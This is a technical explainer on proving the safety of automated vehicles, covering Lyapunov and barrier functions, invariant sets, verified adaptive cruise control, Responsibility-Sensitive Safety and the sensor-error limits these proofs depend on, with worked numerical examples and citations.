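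Brown and colleagues' controller plans four seconds ahead and replans 100 times a second. It looks for the steering that follows the desired path most closely while keeping the car inside the handling envelope. A separate envelope contains the free space between the road edges and any obstacles. If the path conflicts with the envelopes, the car leaves the path. The software heavily penalizes plans that violate the envelopes but doesn't rule them out, so that it always finds some plan to carry out. Allowing these violations weakens the guarantee.

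The group tested the controller on X1, a student-built research car with electronic steering. On a path barely within the tyres' grip, with sideways acceleration of up to 0.6 g, the car stayed within 0.2 metres of the line. It then approached a hairpin bend at 10 m/s, too fast to follow the path. The controller began to react about four seconds before the corner, took the car wide, and steered briefly against the turn when the yaw rate reached its limit. In another test, an obstacle blocked the path mid-bend, and the car passed it and returned to its line without spinning. The controller knew the path in advance, and satellite and inertial sensors measured the car's position and motion, so these tests show how well the control works when perception is nearly perfect.

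The parallelogram is also conservative, because the car could briefly leave the handling envelope and still recover. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, use an ellipse of recoverable states that lets a car drift (slide through a bend on purpose) without spinning out. They confirmed their simulations with a real car on a closed course, where a human driver and the software shared control. An envelope can also trigger a backup controller to take over when the car reaches the edge.

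### How to find the function

Finding a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx is routine when the closed loop is linear, x' = Ax. The rate of change of V is V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. In the lane-keeping example, requiring that V' = −(e² + e'²) gives three linear equations for the three unknown entries of P. More generally, a computer can search for any P that makes V positive and V' negative away from the equilibrium. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities. Their solutions form a convex set, so standard algorithms can reliably find the best P, such as the one that tolerates the largest perception error. A single P can also work for several matrices A, for example one for each of several speeds.

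Sum-of-squares programming extends the search to polynomials. A sum of squares can't be negative, so if a program can rewrite −V' as one, it has proved that V never rises. In the equation for the improved lane-keeping function above, one square is enough. But sines and tyre curves are not polynomials, so engineers have to approximate them first. Sensor readings may not be polynomial either. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that the method cannot handle a lidar whose readings stop at a maximum range.

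Neural networks can represent many more shapes. Researchers train one network as the controller and another as V, search for states where V fails to fall, and train again on those counterexamples. When the search finds no more, a separate program, the verifier, has to prove that none exist. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier. The program takes a box of states and replaces each operation in the networks and the car's equations with straight lines that bound it from above and below. It combines these lines into a guaranteed lower bound on how much V falls in one time step. If the bound is positive, V falls from every state in the box. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

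The verification result is "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out. Near the equilibrium, V hardly changes, so the proofs usually exclude a small region around it. They therefore show that the car gets close to its target, but not that it settles exactly on it.

Verification time rises steeply with the number of state variables. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) verified two-variable systems in about four seconds, but a four-variable system, a cart balancing a pole, took 21 hours. For a six-variable drone they proved only that it never leaves a certain set, which took 58 hours, and for a twelve-variable drone they relied on a million simulated flights. Althoff and Dolan's model of a car has seven variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*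 (2026) reduces the number of boxes by using curved bounds, which fit more tightly but take longer to compute. Linear matrix inequalities can also certify neural networks in the loop, but *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes solving them as a critical bottleneck.

### Results for following a path

Researchers often compare these methods on a vehicle following a circle of 10-metre radius at 2 m/s. The state has two variables, the distance from the circle and the heading error. In 2025 Li and colleagues certified a region about five times as large as the best earlier one. Their verifier took 3.8 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver used in many earlier studies, took 114 seconds.

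The newest result favours a much simpler function. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained neural controllers with five kinds of neural Lyapunov function and with a plain quadratic one, xᵀPx. They verified a square of states first, then added rings around it until the proof failed. Within the first square, the best neural function certified a slightly larger area than the quadratic one (13.6 against 12.1, averaged over five runs, in metres times radians). After the expansion, the quadratic function certified much more, 55.8 against 24.2, and the process took half the time. On a pendulum, the same neural design beat the quadratic function by a factor of 2.5. So a more flexible function can certify more, but it can also be harder to verify outside the region on which it was trained.

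These results are still far from road driving. At 2 m/s on this circle, the sideways acceleration is 0.04 g, so the model can ignore tyre slip, which the handling envelope is meant to address. The controller also receives the true distance and heading.

### Controllers that act on measurements

Yang and colleagues were the first to give formal proofs for neural controllers that receive measurements instead of the true state. They add an observer, a program that estimates the state. At each step it predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and corrects its estimate. The Lyapunov function then depends on both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. If the function falls, both the motion and the estimate settle.

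Their hardest example is a simulated drone that flies at a constant height and measures its distance to the ground along six lidar rays. Verification took 8.9 hours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained the networks on the verifier's bounds to make them easier to verify. For the drone, this made the certified region 164 times as large and verification more than 11 times as fast.

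The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that only the starting state is uncertain. The lidar has no noise, and a short formula gives its exact reading for every position of the drone. A camera has no such formula, so *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of possible perception outputs for each state.

### What stability leaves out

A stable car can stay within the handling envelope and still drive into a stationary lorry, because the envelope is defined by yaw rate and sideslip angle and doesn't account for other road users. Brown and colleagues needed their second envelope for this reason, but in their tests it covered only obstacles that didn't move.

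The envelope also depends on friction, which a car can't measure directly. At 20 m/s the yaw-rate limit is 0.37 radians per second if μ is 0.75, but only 0.15 on snow with a μ of 0.3. A controller that still assumed dry asphalt would accept 0.3 radians per second as safe, twice what the tyres can sustain. *Estimation and Control of Lateral Tire Forces* (Hsu, 2009) presents a way to detect the limit before the car reaches it. The sideways force on a tyre acts slightly behind the tyre's centre, and the method uses this distance to estimate the remaining grip. Hsu tested an envelope controller that used the estimated limits on dry pavement and on gravel. A safety proof would also have to bound the errors in these estimates.

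Althoff and Dolan raise a more basic objection. Whether a car is stable depends on the trajectory it is following, so each planned trajectory typically needs its own Lyapunov function, and there are infinitely many trajectories. Some special controllers avoid this, but only if the model matches the car perfectly, and in practice load, friction and wind all vary. Input-to-state stability partly answers the objection because it can treat wind or a changing load as another bounded error, though this makes the bound on the driving error larger. Stability still depends on the trajectory, however. The path-tracking proofs above hold for one circle at one speed, and a bend with a different radius needs a new proof.

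## How do invariant sets keep a car safe without a time limit?

A Lyapunov function proves more than safety requires. A car that wanders from side to side within its lane is safe even if it never settles in the middle. An invariant set made up of safe states is enough for safety, because a car that starts inside the set never leaves it. The region inside a Lyapunov level set is one example, but an invariant set doesn't need a point or path that the car returns to.

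### Sets the car can choose to stay in

Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller. Engineers who have not yet chosen a controller look for a controlled invariant set, in which some control action can always keep the car inside. Miao and colleagues define such a set R as one that contains no unsafe state and in which every state x has an action u that keeps the next state, f(x, u), in R. In traffic, the next state also depends on other drivers' behaviour, w, so the same u must keep f(x, u, w) in R for every permitted w.

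The set of all safe states is rarely controlled invariant. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can save it. A simple algorithm finds and removes such states. Let C₀ be the set of all safe states, and let Pre(C) be the set of states from which some action leads into C whatever the others do. Each round computes

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∩ Pre(Cₖ),

which keeps only the states from which the car can guarantee to stay in Cₖ for one more step. When a round removes nothing, the algorithm has reached a fixed point, and what remains is the largest controlled invariant set.

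Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 4 m/s. At the start of each second it can lower its speed by 1 m/s, and it then travels at the new speed for that second. The first round removes every distance below 3 metres, because the car travels at least that far in the next second. The second round removes distances below 3 + 2 = 5 metres, and the third removes those below 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. The fourth round removes nothing, so at 4 m/s the car needs 6 metres to stop.

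An unfinished calculation gives no guarantee. After two rounds, the set still includes a car that is 5 metres from the wall and will hit it. With continuous variables, the calculation may never finish. The set can be approximated, but the approximation must be smaller than the true set, whereas an approximate reachable set must be larger.

As with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In every round, the program has to check each point against each action and each disturbance. Some programs avoid the grid by describing the set with linear inequalities, but the number of inequalities can also grow steeply from round to round. For larger problems, engineers often propose a formula for the set and then prove that the set is invariant.

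### The safe gap, worked out by hand

In the car-following example, such a formula comes from stopping distances. A car that brakes at a rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the lead car at up to 8 m/s². If d is the gap and vE and vL are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the lead car, define

h = d − vE²/12 + vL²/16.

This is the gap that would remain if both cars braked as hard as they could until they stopped. Now suppose that the ego vehicle brakes fully while the lead car does whatever it likes, with acceleration aL. The gap changes at the rate vL − vE. The term −vE²/12 rises at the rate vE, because the ego vehicle is slowing down, and the last term changes at the rate vL·aL/8. Together,

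h' = vL − vE + vE + vL·aL/8 = vL(1 + aL/8).

The lead car doesn't reverse, so vL is never negative, and aL is never below −8. Under full braking, h' is therefore never negative, so h doesn't fall.

The gap also can't close while h is positive. If d reached zero with h above zero, vL²/16 would have to be larger than vE²/12, so the lead car would be at least 15% faster than the ego vehicle. The gap would then be growing, so it can't have just closed. The states in which both d and h are positive therefore form a controlled invariant set.

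With both cars at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 33.3 metres to stop and the lead car needs 25, so the gap must be more than 8.3 metres if the ego vehicle brakes instantly. If it holds its speed for 0.5 seconds before braking, h can fall at up to 20 metres per second, or 10 metres in total, so the gap must be more than 18.3 metres. No permitted behaviour of the lead car can then cause a collision, including braking, releasing the brakes and braking again.

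The argument fails if the ego vehicle can brake harder than the lead car. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 6 m/s², the same formula, with the reaction time, gives a gap of 10 + 25 − 33.3 = 1.7 metres. But during the half-second delay the gap shrinks by 0.75 metres and the ego vehicle becomes 3 m/s faster than the lead car. It needs another 1.5 seconds of harder braking to match speeds, during which the gap would shrink by a further 2.25 metres. The cars therefore collide while both are still moving, even though this gap is safe according to the formula. The remedy is to calculate as if the ego vehicle braked no harder than the lead car can, which gives a safe gap of 10 metres.

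### A filter on the driver's commands

A car that braked fully all the time would be safe and useless. A barrier function allows normal driving by limiting how fast h may fall. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, use the condition

h' ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If some available action satisfies the condition in every state of the set, h is a control barrier function.

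In the car-following example, let u be the ego vehicle's acceleration and assume the worst about the lead car, aL = −8. The condition then becomes

u ≤ 6(γh/vE − 1).

If γ is 1 per second and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² when the gap is 38.3 metres, where h is 30. At 28.3 metres it may not accelerate. At 18.3 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 8.3 metres it must brake fully. A larger γ lets the ego vehicle come closer before the limit takes effect.

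The filter takes the command that the planner or driver wants and finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition. A request for 1 m/s² at 38.3 metres passes unchanged, while the same request at 18.3 metres becomes −3. The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Here the solution is a single formula. The filter doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be an old cruise control or a neural network. It does depend on d, vE and vL, and an error in any of them changes the limit on u. (Later versions of the condition add a margin for measurement error.)

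### Cruise control built from its safe set

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and a set distance behind a slower car. It is one of the most common comfort features in cars, but Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek point out in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) that current systems are not safe in all driving conditions and need human supervision.

Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, computed the safe set first and derived the controller from it. They translated an ISO standard for cruise control into temporal logic. The car must always stay at least one second behind the car ahead, must eventually settle 1.4 seconds behind it or at the driver's chosen speed, and must not brake harder than 0.3 g, a limit chosen for comfort. The model's three variables are the car's speed, the lead car's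 speed and the distance between them.

They ran the fixed-point algorithm in two ways. With sets described by linear inequalities, it finished in under two minutes on a desktop computer. With a grid, building the model took 70 hours and finding the controller took 18 more. The grid calculation always ends and can handle nonlinear equations directly, but any change to the car's parameters means rebuilding the grid model.

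Nilsson and colleagues then tested both controllers in CarSim, an industry simulator whose car model has more than 30 variables. When a new car cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed down, both controllers met every requirement. They also used the safe sets to supervise a crude controller that broke both the braking limit and the one-second minimum when it ran alone. The supervisor overrode it during the critical seconds and then returned control. The software ran 100 times a second on a radio-controlled car.

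The guarantee depends heavily on what the lead car may do. In the main calculation, it brakes at no more than 0.97 m/s², about an eighth of the limit in the example above, and drives no faster than 20 m/s. When Nilsson and colleagues allowed braking of up to 3 m/s² and speeds of up to 35 m/s, the safe set shrank noticeably. No controller can guarantee safety if a slow car cuts in directly ahead, so the proof covers only cut-ins that leave the car inside the set. Knowing the set explicitly also shows exactly when cruise control must hand over to emergency braking.

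The controller receives measurements of both speeds and the radar distance, up to 200 metres. Nilsson and colleagues ignored sensor noise and delay for simplicity, though they note that existing methods could account for them.

### Adding the steering

Cruise control and lane-keeping affect each other, because a car's response to steering depends on its speed and turning changes its forward acceleration. Xu and colleagues avoid a single seven-variable calculation by giving each system a contract, a set of assumptions about the other system and guarantees in return. Lane-keeping assumes a speed between 15 and 30 m/s, and guarantees that the car stays within 0.9 metres of the lane centre and within limits on its sideways speed and rate of turn. Cruise control assumes those limits and guarantees the speed range. If each system meets its contract, the two are safe together, even if they come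 from different suppliers.

For lane-keeping, the group used a computer to search for a polynomial barrier function with sum-of-squares programming. The search alternated between improving the steering rule for a fixed function and enlarging the safe set for a fixed steering rule. For cruise control, the same method gave needlessly long following distances, which would encourage other drivers to cut in, so the group instead used formulas much like h, derived from the physics of braking.

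In CarSim, the combined system stayed within all its limits while following a lead car along a road whose curvature changed abruptly. It never steered by more than about 3.5 degrees or braked harder than 0.25 g. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) reports a physical test in which a small wheeled robot stayed in a lane while following another robot. Neither test used a real car on a road, and the contract covers only flowing traffic. If the lead car stops, the ego vehicle can't both stay above 15 m/s and keep its distance.

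The filters treat all seven variables as exact, including the distance to the lane centre and the angle between car and lane, both of which a real car would get from a camera. Xu and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work.

### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

Nilsson's and Xu's calculations hold for particular numbers, such as one car's weight and braking limit. A theorem prover works with symbols, so one proof can cover every value. In 2011 Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that any number of cars on a highway with any number of lanes never collide if they all follow one rule. They proved the case of two cars in one lane with the theorem prover KeYmaera. They proved the case of the full highway in an extended version of KeYmaera's logic, whose rules a computer can also apply.

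The theorem prover KeYmaera uses differential dynamic logic, in which a program can contain both decisions ("brake if the gap is too small") and differential equations for the motion between them. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. To prove this for a control loop that repeats indefinitely, a person usually supplies an invariant. The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it rules out a collision. KeYmaera checks every step of the proof.

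The invariant that Loos and colleagues use is h > 0 in general form, with b for the weakest emergency braking of any car and B for the strongest. A car may accelerate only if the gap is larger than

vE²/2b − vL²/2B + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εvE),

where A is its greatest acceleration and ε is the longest time before it can react to new information. Otherwise it must brake. The last term allows for a car that accelerates as hard as it can until its next chance to react. With A = 2 m/s² and the other numbers from the example, the gap must be more than 22 metres, compared with 18.3 for a car that holds its speed.

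The hard part was extending the proof from two cars to a highway. If two cars merge at once, one in front of a third car and one behind it, the third may get requests to slow down and speed up at the same time. Loos and colleagues avoid this conflict by making each car responsible only for its distance to the car ahead. A car that changes lanes must find a gap that is safe both in front and behind, and it counts as being in both lanes until it finishes moving over. The highway proof reuses the two-car proof, so a new controller needs a new proof only for the two-car case.

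The theorem requires every car to know which car is ahead and to receive accurate information about it within time ε. Loos and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult with on-board sensors alone, and suggest that cars broadcast their positions. Their proof covers straight lanes, and they leave sensor inaccuracy to future work. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) analyses the trade-off in choosing ε when cars communicate by radio. A longer ε makes it more likely that an update arrives in time, but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

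Later proofs bring the method closer to product design. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* uses KeYmaera to verify an abstract cruise control, then shows that a more detailed design preserves its safety. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) verify a safety controller that sits between an ordinary driving controller and the car. The safety controller receives a critical position and speed, for instance "standing still at the traffic light", and must prevent the car from exceeding that speed at or beyond that position. In their model the driving controller may request any acceleration within its limits, so the proof holds even if the driving controller is a neural network. They compared five versions and found that small changes in the decision rules created dangerous special cases. The proof assumes that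 the critical position and speed, which come from other software that interprets the scene, are correct.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. They start from five rules:

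- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, they give a formula for the minimum safe distance. Rearranged, it is identical to the condition Loos and colleagues proved six years earlier, so it also gives 22 metres in the example. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may continue for its reaction time, accelerating no harder than A, and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. By induction, a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead. If everyone follows the full set of rules, no accidents happen. If someone doesn't, the formulas can be used to identify who was responsible, so the guarantee is similar to the legal safety of reachability analysis.

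The rules apply to two vehicles at a time, so a car calculates the acceleration that each nearby vehicle permits and uses the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, because the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The required gap depends on numbers that the car behind cannot measure, especially how hard the car ahead can brake. If the example assumes 6 m/s² instead of 8, the gap falls from 22 metres to 13.7. If the car ahead could stop instantly, as it might on hitting a lorry, the gap would have to be 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that very cautious values would make normal traffic impossible, and want regulators to choose reasonable ones. They also suggest a higher value of b for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than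 human drivers. But their proof, like the one above, holds only when b is smaller than B, the braking limit of the car ahead.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, to prove that the rule for following another car is both safe and optimal. Software then translates the verified model into Python while preserving the proof, so that simulations can test whether their cars move as the model assumes.

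Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that the positions and speeds of all relevant road users relative to the lane are known. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and address it with independent sensor systems and checks against recorded data.

### Where a car can safely stop

The fail-safe trajectories from reachability analysis end with the car at rest in a safe place. Standing still is not always safe, for example on a level crossing, and on a motorway it may be better to keep driving at a sufficient distance behind another car. Pek therefore requires each fail-safe trajectory to end in an invariably safe set, which contains states from which the car can remain safe at all times. This set changes as traffic moves, so the car has to compute it while driving.

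Calculating the exact invariant set would take too long, so Pek computes a smaller set that is certain to lie within it. The smaller set uses a safe distance, which lets the car brake behind the vehicle ahead, as in the derivation above, and an evasive distance, which lets it steer around that vehicle into free space. At higher speeds swerving can take less room than stopping, so the evasive distance adds states that a braking rule alone would reject. The planner can include both distances as linear constraints, which keeps its calculations fast.

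A finite plan that ends in an invariant set is enough to keep the car safe without a time limit. The car needs detailed predictions only until the plan reaches the set. Invariance guarantees safety after that, as long as other road users keep to the rules in the model.

Unlike the cruise control proofs, Pek's method allows for measurement errors, because its predictions start from a set of possible positions and speeds for each road user. The true values must lie inside that set. If perception misses a pedestrian, the method has no set for them, and the car may classify a state as invariably safe when it is about to hit that pedestrian.

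## What do these proofs require of the sensors?

A missed pedestrian undermines the other proofs in the same way. Althoff and Dolan set out what they need from the sensors before they calculate anything. Their 2014 method rests on four assumptions:

- The sensors detect every road user who matters for the safety of the plan. The measurements may be inexact, as long as the possible error is known.
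- The models of the ego vehicle and of other road users cover everything these can really do.
- The limits on sensor noise and disturbances always hold, or hold with a stated probability such as 99.999%. In the second case, safety is also only probable.
- Other road users obey the traffic rules until the sensors detect a violation.

All four depend on the sensors. Even the assumption about traffic rules works only if the car detects that another driver has left the lane. Detecting everyone is a different kind of requirement from measuring accurately, because a larger set can cover an error in a cyclist's position but not a cyclist the car hasn't detected.

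### Where the error limits come from

For the lane changes in Pittsburgh, Althoff and Dolan assumed that the measured position was accurate to within 6 centimetres in each direction and the heading to within 0.15 degrees. They also assumed errors of at most 0.06 m/s in speed, 0.43 degrees per second in yaw rate and 0.02 degrees in the angle of the front wheels. The limits for position and heading come from the manufacturer's noise specification. They modelled this noise as a normal distribution and set the limit at three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of readings. They estimated the other limits from recorded data.

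The proof needs each sensor reading to have more than a 99.7% chance of staying within the limits. It divides the 7.5-second manoeuvre into 750 steps, and the limits have to hold in every one. If the car takes one reading per step and the errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.997^750, or about 10%. With three readings per step, two for position and one for heading, it is about 0.1%.

Real errors are not independent. An error in satellite positioning usually lasts for many readings, so more manoeuvres will pass without a violation than calculated here, but each violation will last longer. If a reading falls outside the limits, the proof no longer covers that manoeuvre. The reading doesn't cause a crash by itself, because the reachable set allows for the worst combination of errors and the car is rarely close to the edge of the set.

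If the errors followed the bell curve exactly, widening the limits to 4.6σ, or about 9 centimetres, would keep all 750 readings of one quantity within them with a probability of 99.7%. But a standard deviation describes typical errors. An engineer can't use it to work out how often a satellite signal reflected by a building will put the car's estimated position metres away from its true one.

Althoff and Dolan propose widening the limits on disturbances such as rough tarmac whenever a test drive reveals a value outside them. But test drives can never show that the limits are wide enough.

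The errors allowed for the simulated vehicles were much larger (5 metres along the road, 1 metre across it, and 1 m/s in speed), but no sensor had to meet these figures.

### What an error costs in each kind of proof

Reachability analysis needs a starting set that contains the true state of the ego vehicle, one for each nearby road user, and an error set that contains the noise in every later reading. Larger errors make these sets larger, so the safety check rejects more plans.

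A Lyapunov proof requires sensor errors to be small compared with the stability envelope. In the lane-keeping example, the proof with the best quadratic function held for errors of up to 0.78 metres. Stability also lets the car recover from brief sensor failures. If the lane detector is wrong by 2 metres for a tenth of a second, a car at rest in the lane centre drifts about 7 centimetres and then returns. More generally, if the car is still inside the envelope when the bad readings stop, the proof applies again from that moment.

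A proof by invariance tolerates less sensor error. It requires a guarantee at every step that the car's true state, not just the estimate, is inside the safe set. Near the edge of the set, a single reading that overstates the safety margin can permit an action that takes the car outside, where even full braking may not keep it safe.

The car-following example shows how perception errors increase the required gap. With exact measurements and both cars at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 18.33 metres. Suppose instead that measurements may be off by 2 metres for the gap and 1 m/s for the lead car's speed. A lead car measured at 20 m/s may be driving at 19, in which case it can stop in 22.56 metres instead of 25. This adds 2.44 metres to the required gap. The measured gap may also be 2 metres too long, so it has to be at least 22.77 metres.

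The speed error therefore adds more to the required following distance than the gap error does, and its effect grows with speed. At 35 m/s (126 km/h), misjudging the lead car's speed by 1 m/s adds 4.3 metres. Delay also adds distance. If perception takes 0.1 seconds longer than planned to detect that the lead car is braking, an ego vehicle at 20 m/s needs another 2 metres.

One can also start from the system and calculate how much sensor error it tolerates. Nilsson, Fredriksson and Ödblom did this in *Verification of Collision Avoidance Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2014) for an emergency system that brakes or steers to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead. They first proved that, with exact measurements, the system intervenes whenever a collision is certain and never while the driver could still avoid one. They then looked for the largest error in the measured distance that could not trigger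 an unnecessary intervention. It was 0.25 metres across the whole safe set, but several metres in some parts of it. A single accuracy requirement for a sensor is therefore stricter than necessary in most situations. The 0.25-metre limit protects only against unnecessary interventions, not missed ones.

### A barrier function with a margin for error

The filter in the previous section uses a barrier function h to limit what the planner may do, and it treats every measurement as exact. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for perception error. Write the rate of change of h as p(x) + q(x)·u, where p(x) is the change that happens without any control action and q(x)·u is what the action u adds. The original filter then requires

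p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ −γh(x).

The car doesn't know x. It knows only an estimate x̂, which is wrong by at most ε. Let Lp, Lq and Lh be the Lipschitz constants of p, q and γh, meaning the most that each can change per unit of change in the state. If the car calculates p from the estimate, the result is wrong by at most ε·Lp, and the same goes for q and γh. Subtracting all three possible errors gives the robust condition

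p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε(Lp + Lh + Lq·|u|) ≥ −γh(x̂).

If the estimate satisfies this condition, the true state satisfies the original one. The |u| term makes the condition stricter for strong actions, because their effect is less certain. Finding the nearest permitted action remains a convex problem, so standard software can solve it as the car drives.

In the car-following example, with the same errors of 2 metres and 1 m/s, the true h may be up to 4.4 metres lower than the calculated one. At a measured gap of 38.3 metres, the filter permits an acceleration of 1.7 m/s² instead of 3. At 28.3 metres, where the car could previously hold its speed, it must brake at 1.3 m/s². Below 12.8 metres, the required braking exceeds the brakes' limit of 6 m/s², so the guarantee ends there instead of at 8.3 metres. These figures use the exact worst case for each measurement. The general formula represents the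 whole error with a single number, ε, and would subtract at least 6 metres instead of 4.4.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues also turn the condition around to find the largest error that perception may make in a given state:

ε < max{ |q(x)| / 2Lq, (p(x) + γh(x)) / 2(Lp + Lh) }.

The error is tolerable if the controls affect h strongly enough to outweigh it, or if the car would be safe even without acting. This assumes that control actions can be as large as necessary, but braking force is limited.

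Engineers can use the limit to decide where to collect training data. Suppose that the error in a given state is at most L·r + σ/√N, where N is the number of training images taken within a distance r of that state, L measures how quickly the scene changes and σ measures the noise in the data. This bound holds with high probability for one class of statistical methods. To keep the error below a limit ε̄, engineers need more than (σ/(ε̄ − L·r))² images near that state. They should therefore collect the most images where the proof tolerates the least error, even if the car rarely drives there. Dean, Taylor and colleagues note that machine learning research usually studies the average error, while a safety proof needs a bound on the error in every state.

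The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A regression model trained on 800 images from a fixed virtual camera estimated the Segway's position and tilt, and the filter assumed errors of at most 0.2. From the same start, the Segway left its safe set under the original filter but stayed inside under the robust one. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, so the true values may be higher.

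Later work deals mainly with the drawbacks of the margin. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues write that earlier robust filters can be far too cautious, or leave no permitted action at all. Their version adjusts its parameters as the vehicle moves, and they demonstrated it on a tracked vehicle driving between obstacles. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), larger margins give stronger guarantees, but very large ones make the commands jump in response to tiny changes in the state. The size of the error still has to be established separately. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses machine learning in the filter itself, but still assumes a known error bound.

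### Staying close to the training data

A network trained on images from the middle of the lane may be accurate there and much less accurate near the edge. Its error bound then holds only while the car stays near the middle, and the car stays there only while the error is small. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, found a condition under which this circular argument works. It applies to vehicles whose motion follows a known linear equation, and it combines two inequalities:

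perception error ≤ R₀ + S·(distance from the training data)

distance from the training data ≤ D + G·(largest perception error)

R₀ is the largest error on the training data itself, and S is the rate at which the error can grow away from it. D is the distance that would arise even with perfect perception, for instance because the planned path differs from the training drives. G measures how strongly the controller turns perception errors into driving errors. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

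distance ≤ (D + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G).

This holds as long as S·G is less than 1 and the resulting distance lies within the region where S is valid. The perception error is then at most (S·D + R₀)/(1 − S·G). To satisfy the condition, an engineer can lower S by improving the network or lower G by choosing a controller that reacts less to its measurements, but such a controller also follows the planned path less closely.

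In the lane-keeping example G is 1, because a car that starts at rest in the centre never moves farther off centre than the largest perception error. Suppose all the training images come from the centre, where the error is at most 0.1 metres. If the error can grow by 0.2 metres for every metre off centre, the car stays within 0.125 metres of the centre, and if it can grow by 0.8 metres, the car stays within 0.5 metres. If it can grow by a full metre, the detector may report that the car is centred wherever it is, and the controller never steers back. Dean, Matni and colleagues prove that this can happen in a class of systems, so no better proof could remove the condition for those systems.

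They tested the approach in the driving simulator CARLA with images from a dashboard camera. The simulated vehicle moved like a point that can accelerate in any direction and had to follow a fixed course. One perception system was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Another compared each new image with about 200 stored images whose positions were known. With controllers designed by standard methods, the vehicle moved away from the training data until perception failed. With the robust controller, it stayed close to the data in 200 runs.

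The guarantee depends on S, which the researchers estimated by sampling around each training point. With ten samples along each axis, two variables need 100 samples per training point and six need a million. Even then, the true S may exceed the largest slope in the sample by an amount that depends on another unknown constant. The theory also treats the image as a fixed function of the vehicle's state, so the proof would have to be extended to cover changes in the weather. The work convincingly demonstrates that control and perception can be designed together, but it doesn't provide an error bound for roads where nobody has collected images.

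### Limited range and hidden road users

Even a perfectly accurate sensor has a limited range and can't see through a parked lorry. Range alone limits the speed at which a proof can hold. The ego vehicle in the car-following example has a 0.5-second delay and brakes at 6 m/s². If its sensor range is 50 metres and a stationary object may lie just beyond that, it can drive at no more than 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). At 130 km/h it needs a range of 127 metres. Both figures assume that the vehicle detects the object as soon as the object comes into range.

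Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, handle hidden traffic with phantom vehicles like those Koschi uses. Their software compares the edge of the visible area with a map to find where a vehicle with right of way could enter, and places a phantom vehicle at each of these places. The phantom can be anywhere along the edge, its heading can differ from the lane's by up to 22.5 degrees, and it can have any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit. Reachability analysis then predicts all the space the phantom could occupy, as it does for visible vehicles.

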